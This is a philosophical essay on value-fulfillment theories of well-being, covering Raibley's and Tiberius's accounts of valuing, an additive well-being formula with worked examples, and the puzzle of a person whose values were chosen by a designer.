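# Value-fulfillment theories of well-being and the problem of designed values

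## What does it mean for a life to go well for the person who lives it?

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in. According to value-fulfillment theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfills her values, provided that they are coherent and stable and that she approves of them on reflection. These theories belong to a larger family in which a person's own attitudes determine what is good for her. This feature is a source of both their appeal and their difficulty with values that somebody else designed.

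The important word in the definition is "for". Suppose someone gives money to a development charity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses this case to distinguish whether the gift is morally good, whether it is good for the people it helps, and whether it is good for the giver. Even if it is all three, being good for the giver is a different property from being morally good. Philosophers call this goodness for a person prudential value. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, describes it as what we seek for other people when we try to benefit them, which is probably the easiest way to understand it.

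Being useful to others is also different from having a life that goes well for oneself. A surgeon, for example, may save hundreds of lives in a job that makes her miserable. The worth of a society doesn't determine how well each member's life goes either, since a fair and prosperous country can contain people whose lives go badly. Welfarists think that well-being is the only thing that matters in its own right, so a policy or institution is worth having only for its effect on people's lives. But as Sumner (1992) points out in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, accepting welfarism doesn't commit someone to any particular view of what well-being is.

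Some philosophers have doubted that "good for" means anything. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that when I call a pleasure good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure is good or that my having it is good, so the words "for me" add nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Moore assumed what he set out to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every evaluation. I can think it a fine thing that a martyr died for her cause and still think it was terrible for her, and anyone who understands that thought already has the concept of "good for".

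### Four standard theories

A theory of well-being has to list the things that are good for people in themselves and explain what makes them good. Two philosophers can agree on the list but disagree about the explanation. For example, both may count pleasant experiences as good for us, one because they are pleasant and the other because we want them.

Hedonists think well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. The standing objection to this view is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life without your knowing they were illusions. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests they care about more than how their lives feel.

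Desire theorists think that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, whether or not she ever finds out. This explains what is missing in the experience machine, because someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't get that by hallucinating it. The theory has more trouble with Derek Parfit's example of a drug that gives you no pleasure but leaves you each morning with a fierce desire for another dose, which you can always get. If satisfying any desire makes your life better, then becoming addicted to this drug would improve your life.

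Life satisfaction theories hold that a person's well-being consists in her judgment of how her life is going overall. Social scientists like this idea and often measure life satisfaction by asking people to rate it from 0 to 10, but philosophers have mostly neglected the theory. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant argues that it is a type of desire theory that counts only desires about one's life as a whole.

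Objective list theorists name several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, and hold that at least some of them benefit people independently of pleasure or desire. Critics usually complain that this is elitist, because the theorist appears to prescribe goods to people who neither enjoy nor want them.

Value-fulfillment theories are most similar to the desire theory and the life satisfaction theory. They differ from the desire theory in relying on what a person values rather than what she desires. To value something is, roughly, to have a lasting pattern of emotion, motivation and judgment toward it, so Parfit's addict can want the next dose without valuing it.

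### Subjectivism and the resonance requirement

Subjectivism about well-being is the view that what is good for a person depends on her own attitudes. Lin (2017), in *Against Welfare Subjectivism*, strictly defines the position he attacks as the claim that whether a thing is basically good for you, and how good, depends entirely on whether and how far you take "the right kind of favorable attitude toward it under the right conditions". Most of the interesting disputes are about which attitude and which conditions are the right ones. A value-fulfillment theorist holds that the right attitude is valuing, and that the right conditions are set by her requirements of coherence, stability and reflective endorsement.

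There is a narrower usage too. Plant reserves the word for the view that you decide what makes your life go well. His example is a struggling artist who is poor and miserable and keeps meeting with rejection, and who nonetheless judges that her life goes better as a painter than it would as an accountant. Hedonists have to call that a mistake if accountancy would make her happier. Subjectivists in Plant's sense can't, and many people feel that they are right not to. (Plant himself ends up rejecting subjectivism.)

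The most cited reason for giving attitudes this role comes from Peter Railton's 1986 essay, reprinted in *Facts and values* (Railton 2003), which sets aside moral and aesthetic value and asks what a person's non-moral good consists in. Railton held that whatever is intrinsically good for someone must connect with what she would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if she were rational and aware. He thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception" of her good to suppose that it might fail to engage her in any such way. Philosophers now call this condition the resonance constraint, or resonance requirement.

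Hawkins gives the example of Samia, who writes for a newspaper. Suppose people say that being a writer is good for her in itself, as she is now. But writing gives her no pleasure, doesn't make her happy, and leaves her depressed and drained. She doesn't think it is important either, and keeps at it because she needs the money. Given all this, it is very hard to go on believing that writing is intrinsically good for Samia. It may still pay her rent, and she might someday change into a person who loves it, but neither would make it good for her in itself now.

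It is less clear how much engagement the requirement demands. Dale Dorsey takes it to mean that a person must value the thing that is supposed to benefit her. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, thinks this asks too much. Infants, cats and dogs don't seem able to value anything in a serious sense, yet an infant's happiness is surely good for it. He also imagines an adult who spends her life eating, dancing and reading, and enjoys all of it, but doesn't value enjoyment. On Dorsey's reading, her enjoyment doesn't benefit her, and her life is no better for her than one spent staring at a wall without feeling. Fanciullo proposes a weaker requirement, which he calls affective engagement, that a person have some positive feeling in connection with the thing. Hawkins is also permissive. She accepts almost any positive response, including one the person would have had if she had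 known about the good.

It is also unclear whether the requirement supports subjectivism at all. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, separates several ideas that go by the same name: that a good must fit the person, that she must not be alienated from it, that it must not leave her emotionally cold, and that she has authority over it. He describes John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When John gets something ordinary he wanted, a desire theorist has to say he is better off, but John will sincerely deny it. So even attitude-based theories imply that people can be alienated from their own good. Meanwhile, Alwood argues, a hedonist who thinks of pleasure as a feeling that is good regardless of anyone's attitudes can agree that no benefit leaves a person cold.

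I find this persuasive as a point about the burden of proof. Someone who claims that something is good for a person who doesn't care about it has to explain how it benefits her. Resonance rules out telling Samia that she is flourishing, but quite a few rival theories can rule that out too.

### Sumner's condition

L. W. Sumner asks for more than resonance in *The Subjectivity of Welfare* (1995). He proposes that any adequate theory of well-being must explain why prudential value is value for the individual whose life it is. He thinks that subjective theories pass this test because they root a person's welfare in her own concerns, and that the best objective theories, which he traces to Aristotle and Moore, fail it. In his earlier article, Sumner had already described well-being as depending on the individual's "own schedule of interests and concerns". He gave a reason with some moral weight,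 which is that this view respects people's autonomy and individuality, "their say in what is to count as a good or evil" for them.

Sobel (1997), a sympathetic critic, notes in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare* that Sumner states both a weaker and a stronger version of the condition that welfare depends on the subject's attitudes. Sumner sometimes writes that welfare must depend "at least in part" on some attitude or concern of the subject. A sensible objectivist can accept that. She can agree that the best flavor of ice cream for you depends partly on which you prefer, but still hold that living in a grossly unequal relationship is bad for you whatever you think of it. At other times Sumner makes a favorable attitude a necessary condition of every benefit, which the objectivist has to reject.

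The stronger version has its own difficulty, because people care about more than their own lives. Sobel imagines someone who, on moral grounds, would rather see ten thousand acres of rain forest preserved than get an important promotion. If an option she prefers less can never be better for her, then the promotion can't be better for her than preserving the forest, which seems wrong. A subjectivist therefore needs a way to pick out the concerns that bear on a person's own welfare, and Sobel, who considers himself a subjectivist, thought in 1997 that nobody had found a convincing one. Value-fulfillment theorists face the same problem, because much of what people value is moral.

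Still, the weaker version of Sumner's condition is hard to reject, and value-fulfillment theories satisfy it easily because their standard for a person's life comes from the person herself.

### Ana and Bea

Imagine two women. Ana is middle-aged and has developed her values gradually over thirty years. She cares about translating poetry, being honest with her friends, and keeping the river near her house clean. She took up translation after failing at something else, and she learned how much honesty mattered to her when she lost a friend over a lie.

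Bea began to exist yesterday. Someone made her as an adult and chose her values, which are the same as Ana's. She is disposed to feel, want and judge as Ana does about poetry, friendship and the river. Bea is as much a person as Ana is. She also knows how she came to exist, so if something is wrong in her case, it isn't that she has been deceived about her past.

Suppose finally that their prospects are equal. Over the next twenty years each will translate equally good poems, keep equally good friends and see the same improvement in the water. The fair comparison is between those twenty years, because comparing whole lives would also count, for or against Ana, the three decades she lived before Bea started.

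Both women find their values compelling, so Railton's requirement gives no reason to treat them differently. Each woman's life also answers to her own concerns, as Sumner requires. Sumner also held that a person's endorsement of her life must be authentic, and others have proposed conditions of their own. The question is whether any requirement on how a person holds her values supports different verdicts for Ana and Bea.

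This question matters in practice because, as Heathwood remarks in *Subjective Theories of Well-Being*, any plausible moral theory gives some weight to an act's effects on others' welfare. People who want to do right by Bea will therefore want to know what benefits her. If they defer to her values, they will help her get what she cares about, but her maker chose those values and could have chosen others.

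John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who, fully informed about her options, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers are prepared to accept that counting grass is the best life for her if she really is informed and not suffering from some neurosis. Now suppose that a groundskeeper who wants the grass counted can create people. He creates someone who values counting grass and gives her a lawn to count. Her life is going wonderfully by her own standard, and he arranged this with almost no effort.

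Plant raises a related worry about people who set the standard for themselves. If my verdict on my life is authoritative, I can decide that it is going as well as it possibly could, and then it is. He thinks this is absurd enough to refute subjectivism. Value-fulfillment theories are less exposed to this problem, because hardly anyone can change what she values by deciding to. But a designer could choose someone else's values in advance to suit whatever life he had in mind for her. Deferring to Ana's values protects her from other people's ideas of how she ought to live, whereas deferring to Bea's seems to give her designer's idea influence from the start.

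We may still have reason to defer to Bea. Her values are the only ones she has, and she cares about the river as much as Ana does. If we use some other standard instead, we are deciding what is good for her, and she could fairly ask why we are better placed to do that than the person who made her.

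## What is it to value something, and to have a value fulfilled?

Anyone who wants to defer to Ana's or Bea's values has to know which of her mental states are values. Both women have cravings, moods and passing wishes, and probably a few principles they profess but never act on. Value-fulfillment theorists use "values" to mean something narrower than any of these. They arrived at this notion largely by asking what goes wrong when a theory of well-being counts every desire.

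### Why desires are not enough

In Parfit's drug example, you crave another injection every morning. The craving is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if it goes unsatisfied for an hour. That never happens, because your supply is assured. The injections have no unpleasant effects, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, uses a case of addiction against the theory that satisfying any desire benefits a person in proportion to the desire's strength. As an addict, you satisfy a very strong desire every morning, so on this theory you benefit greatly every morning. You might hate the thought of becoming an addict and regret it afterwards. But Parfit pointed out that your reluctance and regret would probably be weaker than the daily craving, so the theory still implies that addiction benefits you overall.

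More ordinary desires raise the same problem. A diner whose waiter has forgotten the ketchup may, for a minute or two, want it more intensely than she wants anything in her career. A driver in a rage may want revenge on the driver in front more than anything else. A desire theorist can say that satisfying such desires is bad for people overall because of the consequences. But the theorist still has to count the ketchup and the revenge as large benefits when they come, which Raibley finds implausible.

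The problem, he thinks, is that a desire can be very strong without being about anything the person cares about. Pleasure can also diverge from what she cares about. Suppose someone finds the idea of a permanent drug-induced high repugnant and frightening, but is tricked into one. She enjoys it enormously, so a hedonist has to say that her life is now going extremely well.

Counting only values leaves out mere desires, though. Suppose you pass a market stall, want an apple, buy it and eat it. Eating apples isn't one of your values, so on a pure value-fulfillment theory the apple does you no good. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, concedes that this is wrong and that satisfying a mere desire should count for something, at least when it doesn't conflict with what the person values.

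### Wanting to want, and judging good

A smoker who badly wants a cigarette may also wish she didn't. If asked whether she values smoking, she will probably say no. Philosophers have explained her answer in two ways, and Raibley rejects both.

Harry Frankfurt and David Lewis proposed that to value something is to want to want it. On this view, a smoker who wants to smoke but doesn't want to have that desire doesn't value smoking. But people can also have desires about what they want to want. A teenager might want to want cigarettes because he would like to be that sort of person, and also wish he didn't want to be that sort of person. If a desire about a desire can overrule the original, it is hard to see why a further desire can't overrule that one. Each level only adds another desire, and nothing marks any of them as the one that settles what he values.

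Gary Watson suggested instead that valuing something is judging it to be good or worthwhile. But such a judgment is neither necessary nor sufficient for valuing. People value finishing a marathon, or owning a house near the water, without having any opinion about whether these things are objectively worthwhile. People also judge things good without valuing them. Raibley's example is a repressed gay person who believes that intimacy with the opposite sex is good but feels no desire for it. It would be strange to say that this person values such intimacy.

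### Identification

Raibley holds that a person values something when she has a favorable attitude toward it and stably identifies with that attitude. The attitude may be desire, enjoyment, approval, liking or love. Its object can be almost anything, including a spouse, an antique boat, ice hockey or honesty. Identification is harder to explain. He describes it by three marks, and allows that a borderline case might lack one of them.

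A person who identifies with an attitude doesn't experience it as alien. The smoker's craving may feel like something that happens to her, whereas Ana's wish to get a line of verse right feels like her own. This mark depends on how the attitude feels, not where it came from. Bea knows that her love of the river came from outside, but if it doesn't feel foreign to her, it has this mark as fully as Ana's wish does.

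She is also wholehearted about it. She is disposed to approve of the attitude as representing who she is and who she wants to be, and nothing at any other level of her mind opposes it. She isn't inclined to reconsider it. Raibley takes the idea of wholeheartedness from Frankfurt, who used it to escape the regress of desires about desires, since no level needs special authority when all the levels agree.

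Finally, she treats the attitude as justifying what she does. If a neighbor asks Ana why she spent Saturday dragging tires out of the river, she will consider "I care about it" a good answer. The smoker who slips out of a friend's wedding for a cigarette might cite her craving as an explanation, but she wouldn't offer it as a justification.

Identification counts as stable if it lasts for a long time, even if it sometimes fades. Ana can be sick of poetry for a month and still value it. Valuing something also requires some understanding of what it is. If a man's devotion to a healer depends mainly on a false belief that she can cure the sick, he doesn't value her in Raibley's sense. Raibley admits that it is hard to say how much a person has to know, since people sometimes value things partly for their mystery.

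Some values are more important than others, depending on how strong the attitude is and how stably the person identifies with it. This explains the ketchup case, because the diner's desire is intense but nobody consistently regards such a desire as representative of who she is. It also explains Parfit's drug case, because you would want the injections without identifying with that desire, so getting them wouldn't benefit you.

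However, the reply to Parfit depends on a fact about his particular drug. Raibley thinks you would be unlikely to identify with your craving because the injections don't feel like anything. But suppose a chemist improves the drug so that it produces the craving and also convinces you that the injections are central to who you are. You have no reservations about this at any level, and you cite the injections without embarrassment to justify how you spend your mornings. You also know what the drug is and how it works. By Raibley's three marks, you now value the injections and getting them is good for you, and the chemist has designed this value.

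### Emotion, motivation and judgment

In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Valerie Tiberius, the other main defender of the theory, says that to value something is to have a coordinated pattern of emotions and motivations toward it and to take it to be relevant to how your life goes. Her account doesn't refer to levels. Someone who values being a parent plans time with her child, enjoys that time, and is disappointed when she misses the child's ballet recital. When she considers how well her life is going, she takes into account how she is doing as a parent. Sometimes her emotions, motivations and judgments about her life don't fit together, and then she has the value less completely.

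A person's values will usually be the same on both accounts. Judgment has a larger role in Tiberius's account. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, valuing something, in her 2018 book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, includes judging it good in some way, so that one has a reason to pursue it. But the marathon runner who has no view about the objective worth of marathons presumably thinks that finishing one would be good in some way.

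They are more likely to disagree about people whose judgments and feelings conflict. The reviewer describes a strong-willed ascetic who follows his judgment about how to live and controls the emotions that conflict with it. Perhaps he doesn't fully value the ascetic life, since his feelings are missing from the pattern. Or perhaps he values it completely and his feelings are only an obstacle, in which case his life may be going well as long as he manages them. The reviewer finds support for both readings in Tiberius. On Raibley's account, the ascetic isn't wholehearted, so his self-denial is at best a borderline value.

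### Meeting a value's own standards

Values come with standards of success. Tiberius defines value fulfillment as succeeding by those standards while continuing to think they matter to how well your life goes.

To fulfill a value, a person must actually succeed by its standards, not just believe that she has. If Ana wrongly believes that she is honest with her friends, she isn't fulfilling the value, however satisfied she feels. The same goes for someone who hallucinates a successful career in Nozick's machine. The person must also still hold the value when she succeeds. A lawyer who makes partner a year after she stopped caring about it has succeeded by a standard that no longer matters to her. Raibley similarly counts only the values that a person has at the time.

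People fulfill different kinds of values in different ways. They achieve goals, take part in activities they enjoy, look after the people they love, and promote or live up to ideals. Raibley uses "realize" for all of these, including purely mental activities such as thinking about a philosophical theory.

The standards differ between people as well. In the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Five quick questions for philosopher Valerie Tiberius*, Tiberius explains that fulfillment means living up to the standards a person has for her own values, and that these standards can shift over time, which gives people some room to adjust. Elsewhere she describes Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, for which she has no talent. Jane might fulfill the same values in an art that suits her better. But if the standards are part of the value,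 a designer who gives someone her values also decides what counts as success for her, and can make success easy.

### Bob's arithmetic

Raibley sets out one version of the theory that makes well-being a matter of addition. He later revises it, but it is the simplest version to work with. Whenever a person knowingly realizes one of her current values through her own activity, she receives a benefit in proportion to how important that value is to her at the time. Whenever she fails to realize one, she suffers a harm in proportion to its importance. Her well-being over any stretch of her life is then

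$$W = \sum_i r_i - \sum_j f_j$$

where $r_i$ is the importance of the value she realizes in her $i$-th success, and $f_j$ is the importance of the value she frustrates in her $j$-th failure. Raibley says that well-being depends "mainly" on this sum, because many defenders of the theory think that pain and anxiety are also directly bad for people.

Tiberius gives an example of how this might work. Bob's main values are meaningful work and family life, which compete for his time. One might expect a value-fulfillment theorist to tell him to give up one and excel at the other. Suppose each success or failure at work has an importance of 5, and each one in his family life has an importance of 4. The invented numbers below cover one year in each of three lives Bob could lead.

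| Bob's year | Work | Family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career only | 6 successes, 0 failures: +30 | 0 successes, 5 failures: −20 | +10 |
| Both | 4 successes, 1 failure: +15 | 4 successes, 1 failure: +12 | +27 |
| Family only | 0 successes, 4 failures: −20 | 6 successes, 0 failures: +24 | +4 |

Bob does best by keeping both work and family, even though he fails at each once. If he abandons his family, he gains only two more successes at work, because long hours bring diminishing returns. He also loses more than the successes he would have had at home, because he still values his family and is now failing them. Tiberius adds that overwork would probably damage his health and his enjoyment of life, which he also values.

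But the totals depend on how we count episodes. Suppose we count every family occasion as two, because a day at home contains both a breakfast and a bedtime. Nothing in Bob's life has changed, but the totals are now −10 for the career, +39 for both and +28 for the family. The career used to score higher than staying at home, and now it scores much lower. The formula needs a rule for where one episode stops and the next begins, and it isn't obvious what that rule could be.

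### Whole lives, and who does the work

Tiberius thinks the units of value fulfillment are large, so she doesn't add up episodes. She also thinks the relations between a person's values affect how much fulfillment her life contains. Someone may value running as a means to health, or playing the piano as her way of valuing music, and some of her values will be more central than others. The ideal is a "value full" life taken as a whole. Since the same values can fit together in several ways, a person usually has several roughly equally good lives open to her instead of a single best one. A young person might do about equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker, though her options will be different after twenty years of practicing law.

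This avoids the problem about breakfast and bedtime but gives vaguer verdicts. It may also affect the comparison between Ana and Bea. The formula gives them equal scores if they have the same successes and failures over the next twenty years and their values are equally important. A theorist who assesses whole lives could say that Ana's new translations are worth more to her because they continue thirty years of work. But that benefit would come from how long she has worked, and wouldn't depend on who chose her values.

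Raibley and Tiberius also differ over how much a person has to do for herself. Parfit imagined that you meet a stranger, hope he recovers from an illness, and never hear of him again. If the stranger recovers, it seems odd to say that your life has improved. Raibley deals with this by requiring the person to knowingly help bring the result about. He considers a man in the United States who wants the clear-cutting of the Brazilian rainforest to stop and identifies with that desire, but does nothing about it. When the cutting stops, the man is no better off, and Raibley doesn't think he valued the forest in the relevant sense, because values guide what people do. If the man had raised money for charities that helped save the forest, he would have benefited to some degree.

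In the article on helping others, Tiberius also speaks of pursuing values, but she gives no such test of causal contribution. She says that once you have children, the lives that most fulfill your values are almost certainly ones in which your children are healthy and happy. A child's health can depend far more on a surgeon or on luck than on anything the parents did. By 2022 her view looks closer to Raibley's. According to her summary in *Books & Papers*, her article with Colin DeYoung defines well-being as "the effective pursuit of a set of nonconflicting values".

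A requirement of activity has the same effect on what benefits Ana as on what benefits Bea. On Raibley's view, neither woman benefits if the river gets cleaner only because a factory upstream goes bankrupt. The person whom the groundskeeper created to count his grass still meets the requirement, because she does the counting herself, even though he gave her the value and the lawn.

The two philosophers have since stated a common position in "Value Fulfillment and the Prudential Good", a chapter they wrote together for *The Oxford handbook of normative ethics* (Copp, Rosati and Rulli, 2026). An April 2026 article from the University of Kansas, *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'*, reports that they hold that the most essential building block of well-being is having values and then realizing them through one's own agency. So the joint theory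 still emphasizes a person's own activity.

The article also reports a claim that it is directly good for a person to prize things without conflict, so that her motivations, judgments and feelings are aligned. The additive formula leaves this out. If the claim is right, people benefit from having wholehearted values before they have fulfilled any of them. Bea's designer gave her this benefit from her first day. Raibley told the university that people need to find values that suit their temperament, resources and surroundings, and that finding them is a big part of the challenge. Most people spend years on this, whereas a designer can choose the temperament and the values together.

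### Dahlia's sacrifice

Mark Overvold argued in 1980 that if a person's self-interest is whatever she most wants to do, all things considered, then self-sacrifice is logically impossible. Defining self-interest by what she values seems to raise the same problem. Tiberius discusses Dahlia, who devotes herself entirely to fighting climate change and neglects the other things she values. Dahlia seems to be sacrificing her own good for a moral cause. But if her values determine how well her life goes, and the climate comes first among them, she seems to be doing what is best for herself.

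Tiberius agrees that a theory of well-being shouldn't make moral sacrifice impossible. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she replies that Dahlia gives up long-term fulfillment for what she values most at the moment. To see how this could happen under the formula, suppose that the climate has an importance of 10 for Dahlia, and that friendship, music and health have 4 each. If she realizes her value for the climate and frustrates the rest, she scores 10 − 12 = −2. If she keeps her friends, her music and her health but makes no progress on the climate, she scores 12 − 10 = +2. She can know this and still choose the life that is worse for her, because the climate matters more to her than any one of the others.

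Raibley replies similarly about a twenty-nine-year-old political dissident who lives comfortably and values democratic reform above everything. She joins a protest knowing that she will spend years in prison for it. Raibley argues that what is best for her depends on how well all her values are fulfilled over the rest of her life, including values she will acquire later. If the state executes her, she has very probably given up a great deal of fulfillment, however much she cared about reform.

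The reviewer of Tiberius's book doubts that this is enough. On Tiberius's theory, a person's best interest already takes account of all her values and their relative importance. If Dahlia knowingly acts against it, she must be giving some of her values too little weight, which seems irrational, yet self-sacrifice isn't irrational. This objection seems too quick, because Dahlia cares about the climate and not about her total fulfillment. Her reason to act on a value can be stronger than that value's contribution to her well-being, so she can rationally choose a life with less fulfillment.

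A more committed Dahlia is a harder case for the theory. If the importance of the climate rises to 15 and everything else stays the same, devoting herself to it gives her 15 − 12 = +3, and keeping everything else gives her 12 − 15 = −3. She loses the same friends, music and health as before, but the theory no longer counts this as a sacrifice. It has the uncomfortable implication that people sacrifice less the more they care about a cause.

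Raibley considers a dissident like this, who would hardly care about anything again if she failed to protest. He is inclined to accept that her act may not be a sacrifice, since it expresses who she is, and he points out that this does not reduce its moral merit. He also suggests that an act can be the best one available to a person and still be a sacrifice, if she loses something as basic as her health or happiness by doing it. This second suggestion is more attractive, but it treats health and happiness as good for her in addition to the fulfillment of her values. Raibley's later theory of agency is meant to justify this.

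Without some such addition, the formula has an unpleasant implication about designed values. A designer who wants a devoted worker can make one who values her work and nothing else. Unlike Dahlia, who would have liked to see her friends, this worker can give up sleep, company and comfort without frustrating any of her values, so on the formula she sacrifices nothing.

### A person who values nothing

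Severe depression can leave a person valuing nothing. She then has no values to realize or frustrate, so the formula gives her a score of zero. That would put her above anyone whose failures outweigh his successes, which can't be right. Tiberius says that a life like this goes badly. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees, but doubts that Tiberius is entitled to say so. A person who truly cares about nothing doesn't care that she cares about nothing, so Tiberius appears to rely on something outside that person's point of view in calling her life bad. The reviewer suggests that human beings may have an emotional need to care about something, and that this need goes unmet in such a life.

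One response is that such people are probably rare. Someone with depression may still judge that her children matter more than anything, even though she feels nothing when she sees them and can't get out of bed. Tiberius allows people to have values incompletely, so this person can still have hers. Because she is failing to fulfill them, her well-being score is below zero, as it should be.

Her suffering may also lower her well-being directly. According to the PhilPeople abstract of Raibley's 2022 paper "Less than Zero?", certain experiences are bad for people in a robust sense, and theories of well-being have to recognize them. This covers a depressed person who is in anguish, but it applies less clearly to one who is merely numb.

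To account for the numb person, the theorists need to say that having values is itself part of well-being. Raibley writes in his 2010 paper that the life of someone without any real values may be "positively bad for her", because she is so far from being a flourishing agent. On the joint chapter's view, it is directly good to prize things wholeheartedly. The numb person lacks this good too, although lacking a good isn't obviously the same as being badly off. Tiberius explores a hybrid form of subjectivism in a 2023 chapter whose abstract is on PhilPeople, and its title, "Well-Being, Value Fulfillment, and Valuing Capacities", suggests a similar view. If the capacity to value things matters for well-being, a person who has lost it is worse off even if she no longer minds.

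These replies all partly give up the idea that a person's own values settle what is good for her, because they imply that having values is good for everyone, even someone who doesn't care whether she has any. But they leave open which values she should have. Someone could restore the numb woman's capacity to care and also choose what she would care about.

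## Why require values to be coherent, stable and endorsed on reflection?

Someone choosing new values for the numb woman could easily choose badly. They could give her a passion for the violin when her hands shake, or a love of both solitude and parties. She would have values again, but not ones she could fulfill well. Value-fulfillment theorists therefore put conditions on which values count toward well-being. Tiberius asks that a person's values be somewhat stable and suit her emotions, that she be able to realize them together, and that she see them as making her life go well. Raibley adds that the person must have a fair idea of what she values.

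People who choose for themselves face much the same problem, which the philosopher Connie Rosati describes in *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006). We can't satisfy all our desires, partly because money is limited but more importantly because each of us has only one finite life. Aging also rules out some pursuits long before we die. Someone who wants to become a ballet dancer can't put it off until she is fifty. Each of us therefore has the practical task of forming "a coherent, stable, and attractive ordering of aims", which Rosati equates with developing a conception of our own good.

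Rosati gives two reasons for selecting and ordering our aims. People who never do so will satisfy few of them, and they will also function badly as autonomous beings. Value-fulfillment theorists have two similar reasons for requiring values to be coherent, stable and endorsed on reflection, but they don't always distinguish between the two.

### Fit with feelings and desires

A value fits a person's feelings and desires when she wants to pursue it, usually enjoys doing so, and minds when it goes badly. Raibley reports an example from Tiberius and Alexandra Plakias. Someone claims to value being a college teacher, but teaching students, doing research and sitting on committees make him more and more miserable and cantankerous. His claim carries some authority, but Tiberius and Plakias think his misery defeats it and the job isn't really one of his values.

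A teacher must be able to meet the requirement without enjoying every part of the job, since hardly any teacher likes grading. But pursuing a value over several years takes many steps, and it helps to want to take them. An attorney, for example, can badly want to be a partner without wanting to do any of a partner's daily work. Raibley told the University of Kansas that people who seek status through their jobs tend to end up anxious and exhausted, partly because they may have no inherent motivation for each step and no time to enjoy the results.

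### Values that fit together

In his 2013 article, Raibley calls a person's values coherent if she can realize them jointly over time. Bob's work and family, for example, compete for his time, but he can manage both. Tiberius describes a harder case, in which Joe is gay and belongs to an evangelical church that completely rejects his sexual identity. If Joe deeply values his church and also values having a satisfying romantic relationship, he can't realize both values just by rearranging his schedule.

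The additive formula gives a rough measure of what this conflict costs. Suppose that the church has an importance of 5 for Joe and romance has an importance of 4, and that he can fulfill either one only by frustrating the other. The best he can do is 5 − 4 = +1. If his church accepted him, he could have 5 + 4 = +9. More generally, if two values with importance $a$ and $b$ exclude each other, the conflict costs

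$$(a+b) - |a-b| = 2\min(a,b)$$

A conflict between two values lowers a person's well-being by twice the importance of the lesser value, because she misses the benefit of fulfilling it and also suffers the harm of frustrating it. The loss is therefore small if she barely cares about one of the values, and very large if she cares deeply about both.

Joe shouldn't necessarily give up whichever value matters less to him. Tiberius says that if she were his friend, she would probably try to talk him into joining a different church. But he might be unable to stop believing that living as a gay man leads to damnation, or he might not care much about romance. He might also conclude that his friend had never understood his faith, and so lose one of the few people he could talk to about this.

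Some conflicts are harder to see in advance. Raibley points out that people can discover that the means of promoting one value are incompatible with those of promoting another. A woman might value both her family's paper mill and the river beside it for years before she learns that the mill pollutes the river. Values can also support each other, as when Ana's honesty helps her keep her friends.

Anorexia nervosa is an extreme case of conflict between values. According to Tiberius, the value of thinness competes with the person's physical and mental health, and even with her life, which she needs to fulfill any value at all.

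### How much stability?

A value is stable if the person keeps it over time and after reflecting on it. Most things that people value take years to achieve or maintain, and on Tiberius's theory success counts only if the person still values the thing when they succeed. Someone whose passions last a month will therefore rarely fulfill any of them.

Raibley thinks some values are especially resilient because people work to maintain them. He calls these a person's "ownmost" values. For example, a couple may set aside one evening a week for each other because they want to go on loving each other and know that affection can fade through neglect.

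But Tiberius says that a person's values can be too stable. Jane, the novelist with no talent for novels, might do better if she were less steadfast. Tiberius also says that people's values change profoundly when they have children, and few people would advise new parents to resist this. She thinks it is difficult to decide in practice how much stability a person needs, and she offers no rule for deciding.

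Raibley's 2013 article suggests a partial answer. He thinks a person's values should be responsive to evidence, meaning that they should emerge and evolve in response to information about the world and her own feelings. On this view, Jane's persistence is a fault because she should have learned from years of frustration, while Ana's is fine because she keeps getting evidence that translation suits her. But the word "emerge" concerns how a value began, so the requirement is partly a historical condition.

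### Approval and understanding

A person endorses a value on reflection if she approves of it after thinking about it. For Tiberius, this means judging that the value makes one's life go well. She points out that we expect to have reasons for our values, so we hold them to standards that we don't apply to pleasures or desires. For example, a man who spends every evening playing a strategy game may or may not have a good answer if someone asks what it adds to his life.

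In *Books & Papers*, Tiberius summarizes her 2008 book *The Reflective Life* as arguing that too much reflection is bad for us and that a wise person knows when to stop. So the sensible version of the requirement that values be endorsed on reflection is that a person would approve of the value if they thought about it, not that they keep checking.

Reflection can also go badly wrong. Raibley discusses a passage in which Christine Korsgaard sees a piece of cake in the fridge and wants to eat it. She steps back from the desire, decides that the cake isn't worth the calories, and walks away with a sense of dignity. Nomy Arpaly replied that these could be the thoughts of a woman with severe anorexia who weighs less than eighty-five pounds. Such a woman feels in control of herself and endorses her thinness on reflection. Raibley also quotes Hilary Kornblith's remark that "There is no second-order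 magic." We can make any mistake in assessing a desire that we can make in forming it.

The person must also understand what she values, which is why Raibley doesn't count devotion that is based on a false belief in a healer's powers. He also thinks that attitudes based on serious factual mistakes don't last. But he warns against assuming that knowledge would correct every harmful value, since the woman with anorexia may know what starvation does to the body.

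Some subjectivists require much more than adequate information. They define a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed and rational, or what that version of her would want her actual self to want. Tiberius and Raibley both reject this, for several reasons. It isn't clear what full information would be, or whether having it would improve anyone's preferences. It also isn't clear when to consult the informed person, who might want different things at 18, 50 and 85 just because her tastes changed with age. And someone who knew everything might be so unlike the actual person that her preferences would be a poor guide. If Ana learned that an all-knowing version of herself had lost interest in poetry, she could reasonably wonder why that should matter to her. Requirements of fit, stability and endorsement avoid these problems because they start from the values a person already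 has and concern how well she could live by them.

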